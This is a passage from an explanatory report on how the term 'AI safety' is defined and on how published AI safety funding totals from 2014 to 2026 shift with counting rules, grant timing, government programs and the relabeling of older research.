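A narrow definition also risks excluding discoveries that nobody could have planned. Leech's examples include inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behavior. Three of the 2015 projects used the same basic idea. One of his readers expected progress on fundamental questions to come partly by luck, from academics free to follow their interests. That is a reason to support academic freedom, but it does little to help a safety funder choose between proposals.

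The table applies four definitions to Marta's original project and to a study of bias in hiring software.

| Source | What counts | Marta's original proof | Study of hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leech | Work that helps people control very advanced AI | Slightly, if her methods carry over | Possibly, since he includes parts of fairness research |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Papers that state a need for safe AI | Probably not until she relabels it | Only if the paper states such a need |
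| *What Is AI Safety?* | Projects that aim to reduce harm from AI | Doubtful, because she wrote the controller by hand | Yes |
| Critch, on existential safety | Work that helps to prevent harms as bad as extinction | Gives no score for verification | Somewhat |

The ordinary meaning of "safety" favors the broad definitions. Critch wrote that AI safety includes the safety of self-driving cars, and he used "existential safety" for his narrower goal to avoid confusion. A funder that wants only the narrower kind of work can use that term too, as FLI later did in its doctoral fellowships. If it asks for "AI safety" without further explanation, it has little reason to object when robustness specialists apply.

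### Fairness

Fairness is a harder case than robustness because many people in both fields regard fairness and safety as separate subjects. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research, included fairness in safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2 percent of all AI research, and the annual number more than quadrupled over the period. Notable groups of papers included algorithmic fairness and gender bias, explainable machine learning, tampered training data and the detection of unusual inputs.

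ETO chose this breadth on purpose. *Still a drop in the bucket*, which updates ETO's count to about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, explains that no authoritative definition exists and that the team tried to include everything commonly linked to AI safety or security. The team trained a program to identify these articles and warns that it sometimes includes the wrong ones. ETO did not measure how many of the articles deal with alignment, so its figures are not evidence that tens of thousands do. The 2026 classification of conference papers, by contrast, put fairness in a separate class from safety.

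Fairness papers seldom discuss AI safety as a field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. They classified 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged. Only 59 papers tried to connect the two fields while taking their disagreements seriously, and 32 were openly confrontational.

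"Disengaged" may be too strong for many of these papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. Someone who tests a hiring program for bias may have no reason to mention extinction. The two fields also share some concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They differ more in timing, since ethics researchers mostly study injustice and harms that people already experience, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate risks from more capable systems.

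If many fairness researchers had presented their papers as contributions to AI safety, more fairness papers would probably have mentioned the field. The results are therefore mild evidence against widespread relabeling of fairness papers. They are not evidence about grant proposals, which have a different audience. Researchers could also use the word "safety" without engaging with the field in the way Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured.

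Safety and ethics researchers also rarely work together. *Mind the Gap!* analyzed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two groups. A funder that adopts a broad definition of safety might bring them together, but each group might also apply separately and continue as before.

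### How governments changed the words

The British government's AI Safety Institute treated some fairness research as safety research in 2024. That October it was offering grants for "systemic AI safety", which concerns the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. Its guidance to applicants that month, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, excluded research on AI models themselves, such as training a model to make fewer factual errors, so Ines's original work on road signs would probably have been ineligible. But the guidance suggested studying whether AI in the emergency services might reinforce societal biases, and whether biased transport systems could affect people's access to services.

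In February 2025 the government renamed the organization the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* still included the suggestions about bias, under a banner with the new name. The page is old and the institute may not have revised it, so it is weak evidence of current policy. Still, someone who read both the announcement and the page would have had trouble telling whether a study of bias was welcome.

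The United States went further. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had sent a new agreement to outside researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute. In it, NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

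No study appears to have measured how these changes affected the way researchers describe their work, but the incentives are easy to see. A researcher testing ambulance dispatch software might find that people in some districts of a city wait 12 minutes on average, while people in others wait nine. With the same data and calculation, she could have called this work systemic safety in a British application in 2024, would call it fairness at an ethics conference, and might have called it a test of reliability across locations in an American application in 2025.

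Relabeling of this kind can be a way to keep existing funding. A researcher who drops the word "fairness" to protect a project she has run for years has a different motive from someone who adds "safety" to win a new grant.

The change from "safety" to "security" gives Ines a similar choice. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) associates safety with avoiding harm when nobody is attacking the system, so her work on deliberately altered road signs would count as security. If she applied to a funder interested in security, she would have a reason to change "worst-case disturbance", the wording that suited NSF, back to "attacker".

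Some researchers probably changed what they studied after 2025, especially if they depended on government money and their project could not fit the new priorities. Others may have stopped working on fairness because their grants ended. A keyword count of papers could not distinguish these changes from changes in vocabulary, and neither could any total based on how people describe their grants.

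## What did the reported totals of safety funding measure?

The best-known early totals measured how much people spent on work that they described as AI safety. Researchers could therefore raise the total by relabeling an old project, and millions in government spending on similar research could be left out because it wasn't described that way. Relabeled technical projects from the 2015 call account for at most about 18 percent of the 2016 total. Decisions about what to count, and in which year, made a much larger difference.

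### One project, two payers

Seb Farquhar's estimate, first posted on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, appears in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

| Year | Estimated spending | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and MIRI did almost all the work |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | MIRI grew, and a few company researchers became involved |
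| 2016 | $6.56 million | FLI's grantees began work, and companies expanded their teams |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New university centers opened |

Farquhar counted projects that identified themselves as focused on AI safety, or that people in the field pointed out to him. He left out anyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. He said the relevance of such work was much harder to judge and its budgets much harder to find. He thought his data "moderately-well" represented the people who explicitly believed they were working on AI safety.

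Under this rule, a verification project counted if FLI paid for it but usually not if NSF did. For example, Alex Aiken's FLI grant of about $100,000 for verifying AI software appears in Farquhar's public spreadsheet as $0.04 million for 2016, because Farquhar assumed that all FLI grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent of their money in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later.

Suppose FLI had given Marta $150,000 to finish her planned proof about the warehouse robot. The grant would have added $55,500 to the 2016 total without producing any new research. It would have added the same amount if she had used the money to switch to studying self-modifying programs, so the total doesn't show whether researchers changed their work or only relabeled it.

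Farquhar did not count every project that FLI funded. He excluded near-term policy, and his spreadsheet has no row for Peter Asaro's project on legal liability for AI or Heather Roff's on autonomous weapons. He seems to have been less strict with technical projects, since he included several on verification and robustness. He sorted FLI's projects into categories by reading their abstracts, which is also where researchers relabeling existing work would add safety terms.

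### Taking the older fields out

Readers can use the spreadsheet to estimate how much relabeling could have mattered. Technical safety research accounts for about $4.65 million of the 2016 total.

| Technical research in 2016 | Rows | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, including its FLI grant | 2 | 1.84 |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | 3 | 1.60 |
| FLI's academic grants in older fields | 9 | 0.57 |
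| FLI's other academic grants | 11 | 0.59 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 1 | 0.05 |
| Total | 26 | 4.65 |

The nine grants in older fields concern robustness, verification, explanation or security, judging mainly by their titles.

| Project | Institution | $ million in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster verification of AI-based cyber-physical systems | Carnegie Mellon | 0.07 |
| Explanations for complex AI systems | Carnegie Mellon | 0.07 |
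| Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong | Georgia Tech | 0.05 |
| Robust and transparent AI via anomaly detection and explanation | Oregon State | 0.07 |
| Verifying deep mathematical properties of AI systems | Stanford | 0.04 |
| Predictable AI via failure detection and robustness | Stanford | 0.09 |
| Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents | Stanford | 0.09 |
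| Security evaluation of machine learning systems | Melbourne | 0.04 |
| Towards safer inductive learning | Illinois at Chicago | 0.05 |

The other eleven are mostly about human values, ethics, oversight or machines that reason about themselves. They are less likely to be old projects under new titles, but a cautious reader might remove them too.

| | Total for 2016 | Change in total | Growth since 2015 |
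|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $6.56 million | | 100% |
| Without the nine grants in older fields | $5.99 million | −9% | 83% |
| Without all 20 academic grants | $5.40 million | −18% | 65% |

These are upper bounds for the technical grants, because nobody has shown that the researchers relabeled all of this work. Some researchers, including Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State, described their projects as new. A relabeled project can still be relevant, so subtracting it could understate how much useful research took place. The bounds don't cover grants for policy or strategy, and they are slightly imprecise because Farquhar rounded each row to the nearest $10,000.

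Spending grew by almost two-thirds in 2016, even on the harshest assumption. Most of the remaining growth came from companies and research on strategy and ethics.

Relabeling could have distorted the count of groups in the field more than the amount they spent. Farquhar wrote that more than 50 organizations had explicit AI safety programs in 2016, up from essentially two in 2014. His spreadsheet shows 44 programs with some spending in 2016, and at least 31 of them are single projects from FLI's 2015 list. The nine grants in older fields make up 20 percent of the 44 programs but only 9 percent of the money. All 20 academic grants together make up 45 percent of the programs.

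If the nine grants funded relabeled research, counting them exaggerated the field's growth when the money arrived and understated it a year later. Farquhar's forecast implies that spending would rise by 60 percent in 2017. Without the nine grants, the increase would be 67 percent, because FLI's grantees had less money to spend that year than in 2016.

A change in what Farquhar counted affects the 2017 forecast more, accounting for about a quarter of the predicted increase. The spreadsheet lists CFAR, the rationality training center, at $0.04 million in 2016 and $1 million in 2017. The first figure matches 37 percent of its $111,757 grant from FLI, while the second is a guess at its whole budget. According to AI Impacts, CFAR had already spent $920,000 in 2015, a year for which the spreadsheet lists zero.

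Leaving out CFAR may explain why people later quoted $9.09 million for 2017 instead of $10.5 million. The rows in the spreadsheet add up to $10.07 million, or $9.07 million without CFAR. Farquhar may have revised some figures after publishing.

### Adding one government program

Farquhar's rule also left out relevant work that nobody had relabeled. DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence program aimed to develop machine learning systems that can explain their conclusions to their users. Its budget for fiscal year 2017 was $11.09 million, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018). That was more than Farquhar's forecast for the whole AI safety field. One of the nine FLI projects, at Carnegie Mellon, was also about explanations, and it counted for $0.06 million in 2017.

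Adding DARPA's program would raise the 2017 total from $10.5 million to about $21.6 million. The sum is inexact because the government's fiscal year begins in October and a budget is not the same as spending, but these differences are small compared with the amount the program adds.

A second DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, grew out of the first. It aimed to guarantee that vehicles and other machines with learning components would operate safely in uncertain environments. Marta's mixed proposal, with its neural network controller, would have fitted it well. The table combines the 2017 figure with later ones from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019).

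| Fiscal year | Explainable AI | Assured Autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.1 million | | $11.1 million |
| 2018 | $17.4 million | $15.7 million | $33.1 million |
| 2019 | $18.8 million | $17.5 million | $36.4 million |
| 2020 (requested) | $26.1 million | $25.6 million | $51.6 million |

In February 2018 DARPA planned to spend $22 million on Explainable AI in fiscal 2019, but a year later it reported $18.8 million. The difference of about $3.2 million is more than FLI's 20 academic technical projects spent in 2016 and 2017 combined, on Farquhar's assumptions.

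Not all of the money in these programs should count as safety research. DARPA wanted military users to understand AI systems well enough to trust and deploy them, which could increase the use of such systems. Someone who defines safety as preventing human extinction might count very little of the money. But even a small relevant share would affect the total. If just over 4 percent of the Explainable AI budget in 2017 was relevant, omitting it made the total too low by as much as counting all nine FLI grants in older fields made it too high, assuming those grants had no safety value. If 10 percent was relevant, the omitted $1.1 million would exceed the $0.99 million that Farquhar assigned to all 20 academic grants that year.

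A consistent total would have to treat every other government program the same way, along with verification and robustness research at companies. Gavin Leech's estimate of hidden academic work had the same problem, because it depends mostly on how much of that work is relevant. Farquhar avoided the problem by counting only people who said they worked on safety. That was a reasonable way to describe a community, but it could not measure worldwide spending on safety research.

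### Which year, and whose money

Totals also differ because people count money at different stages. The Future of Life Institute announced its 2015 round as an $11 million program, roughly the combined donations from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, but planned to hold back $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising. It has put the total awarded at both $7 million and $6.5 million. Farquhar estimated that the grantees spent nothing in 2015.

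If he had counted FLI's awards when it announced them, the total would have been about $10 million in 2015 and $4 million in 2016. The field would have appeared to shrink by more than half in the year most of the funded researchers started work.

This problem became worse as grants became larger. One overview of AI safety funding, updated in January 2025, adds up major donors' grants by year. A reader's copy of an earlier version of the data gives $43.2 million for 2017, $4.3 million for 2018 and $63.8 million for 2019. The drop in 2018 probably reflects the timing of awards rather than a near halt in safety research, because Open Philanthropy often made large grants covering several years, and each one counted in full in the year of the award. The overview also leaves out a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million that FLI received in 2021, which would have been several times larger than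 all the other donations that year.

Money can also pass through several organizations on its way to a researcher. Open Philanthropy gave money to FLI, which passed it on to grantees, and some of the grantees' universities then reported it in their own budgets. Someone who adds the figures published by all three will count the same dollars three times. Farquhar tried to avoid this by listing an Oxford research center under its host rather than under FLI, which had funded it, but he warned that he might not always have succeeded.

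The figures for companies are guesses. Farquhar talked with some of their researchers to estimate how much of their time went to safety, then assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing. The result was $1.6 million for 2016, almost three times as much as the nine grants in older fields. He noted that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could become about ten times as expensive in his model. If two researchers' costs each rose from $30,000 to $300,000, the total would go up by $540,000, almost as much as all nine grants, even if both continued the same research.

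This has the same effect on the total as relabeling, but it isn't relabeling because the researcher was already working on safety. It probably happened, since several key researchers moved to DeepMind and OpenAI in this period. The later overview estimated that four companies together contributed about $32 million a year to AI safety, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, but left this amount out of its main chart.

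### From totals to claims of neglect

People used these figures mainly to argue that AI safety was neglected. The usual reasoning is that the first researchers on a problem can choose the most promising work, so an extra dollar achieves more when few people are funding it. Funders who believe this have a reason to give more to AI safety and to worry less about whether some of the money goes to relabeled projects.

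The size of the effect depends on which total is used. If every doubling of funding is equally valuable, an extra dollar is worth half as much when the field has twice as much money. Removing the nine FLI grants from the 2017 forecast would then make an extra dollar look about 5 percent more valuable, while adding all of DARPA's Explainable AI program would make it look about 51 percent less valuable. The second adjustment is too large if DARPA's research does little for alignment, because money spent on other problems does not make alignment less neglected.

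A narrow total is the right one for someone who cares only about alignment, provided that the projects in it are about alignment. Farquhar's total doesn't quite meet this condition, because it includes verification and robustness projects if FLI funded them. It also doesn't measure work on AI reliability in general. A donor could use it to argue that few people identified with AI safety in 2017, but would need other evidence to show that few people were working on a particular technical problem.

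Another common figure comes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which put worldwide spending on AI safety in 2020 at $10 million to $50 million. The careers organization 80,000 Hours repeated this figure. DARPA's request for its two programs that year was slightly above $50 million, so the figure evidently did not include most government research of this kind.

When NSF announced its $20 million program on learning systems in 2023, one commenter concluded from the same range that the program roughly equaled a year of global AI safety funding. But NSF planned to spend the money over two years, and a quarter of it came from Open Philanthropy, whose grants were already part of such totals. The range was also out of date. By the later overview's estimates, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, together spent about $76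 million on AI safety in 2023.

The comparison also mixed two counting rules. Most of the researchers NSF funded came from verification, control theory and similar fields. Earlier totals had mostly left out such researchers because their grants did not mention AI safety, but their work was counted once NSF put "safe" in the name of a program. The later overview estimated academic funding for AI safety at about $1 million in a normal year and $11 million in 2023, with the difference due entirely to the NSF program. Some of the increase was probably new research, but part of it may have come from counting kinds of work that earlier totals had left out.

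The overview's estimate of academic funding was very uncertain. The lower bound of $220,000 a year counted only academics in effective altruism, while the upper bound of $64 million included other academics whose work might contribute. The upper bound is about 290 times the lower one, a much larger difference than relabeling in the 2015 round could plausibly produce.

### From 2024 to 2026

Two tables in the discussion of the same overview give different totals for 2024. A reader projected $189 million, and the author later calculated $111.2 million from grant records.

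| Source of money | Reader's projection | Author's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $80 million | $63.6 million |
| FLI | $30 million | $5 million |
| AI companies | $30 million | Not counted |
| British government taskforce | $20 million | Not counted |
| Jaan Tallinn or SFF | $20 million | $13.2 million |
| NSF | $5 million | $10 million |
| OpenAI's grants to outside researchers | Not counted | $9.9 million |
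| Others | $4 million | $9.5 million |

Companies and the British taskforce account for $50 million of the difference. Most of the rest comes from donors who gave less than the reader had expected. The author was interested in risks from very advanced AI and did not try to measure spending on fairness, privacy or disinformation. But the later estimate includes the whole NSF program, many of whose projects concern robots, vehicles and power systems.

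The newest figures, updated on November 1, 2026, come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, a platform for funding projects in public. The bulletin gives no overall total, but its entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its planned giving for catastrophic risks in general |
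| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | An estimate for its "AI resilience" program |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a hiring page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The most it plans to give in all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A target in a job advertisement |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Its main round of recommended grants |
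| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Various |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes up more than half of the 2026 total, but its $1 billion is not only for AI. Its two relevant public lists showed about $287 million in grants for 2026, and Manifund names three more commitments, worth at least $240 million, that are not on them. Using these grants instead of the $1 billion would reduce the total to about $1.38 billion. That is probably too low, because the year had two months left and other grants may not be public. For 2025, Coefficient Giving reported $351 million for technical safety, security and building the field, compared with the $409 million in the table.

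The OpenAI Foundation's program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. The foundation had not published a list of grants, so outsiders could not tell how much went to each. As in climate aid, the problem lies in how the funder defines the category. A foundation can increase reported safety funding by choosing a broader name for a program, even if its grantees describe their work as they did before.

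Similarly, Manifund counts all of SFF's grants, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted SFF's 2025 recommendations by subject and found that about 86 percent of the money went to AI. Counting only the AI grants would lower the 2025 total by roughly $5 million. The analysis relied on a brief look at each grantee's website, so it too depended partly on how organizations described themselves.

Some of the money may also be counted twice. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, separately provided $29 million for SFF's 2026 round. Coefficient Giving also funds BlueDot, one of the seven smaller funders. Manifund acknowledges such overlaps but thinks they do not change the overall picture much, which seems right for a total of this size.

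Forecasts changed a lot within the year. In summer 2026, an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast that Longview would give $350 million. It based this on the total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million in six months, and doubled the increase. By November the forecast had fallen to $200 million, and the $150 million reduction was about 14 times Farquhar's forecast for the whole field in 2017.

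Despite such revisions, donations very probably rose sharply in 2026. SFF had already recommended nearly twice as much as in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's known AI grants had passed the previous year's total. The summer version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been in the field. The increase therefore came mostly from established donors giving more.

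The 2017 and 2026 figures measure different things, so the roughly 176-fold difference between them doesn't show how much AI safety funding grew. Farquhar tried to estimate what people spent during 2017, including at companies, while most of Manifund's 2026 figures are donors' plans and exclude companies' own safety teams. Manifund's main table also omits several outside funders, including FLI, which lists $7.08 million in grants for 2025, and Nvidia, which promised computing power it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

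The table also omits AI Forge, a DARPA and NSF program that funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Each award is about $1.5 million for one year. If Marta won one to verify a robot controlled by a neural network, it would not count toward the total, but a grant from Schmidt Sciences for the same work would, because Manifund includes that foundation.
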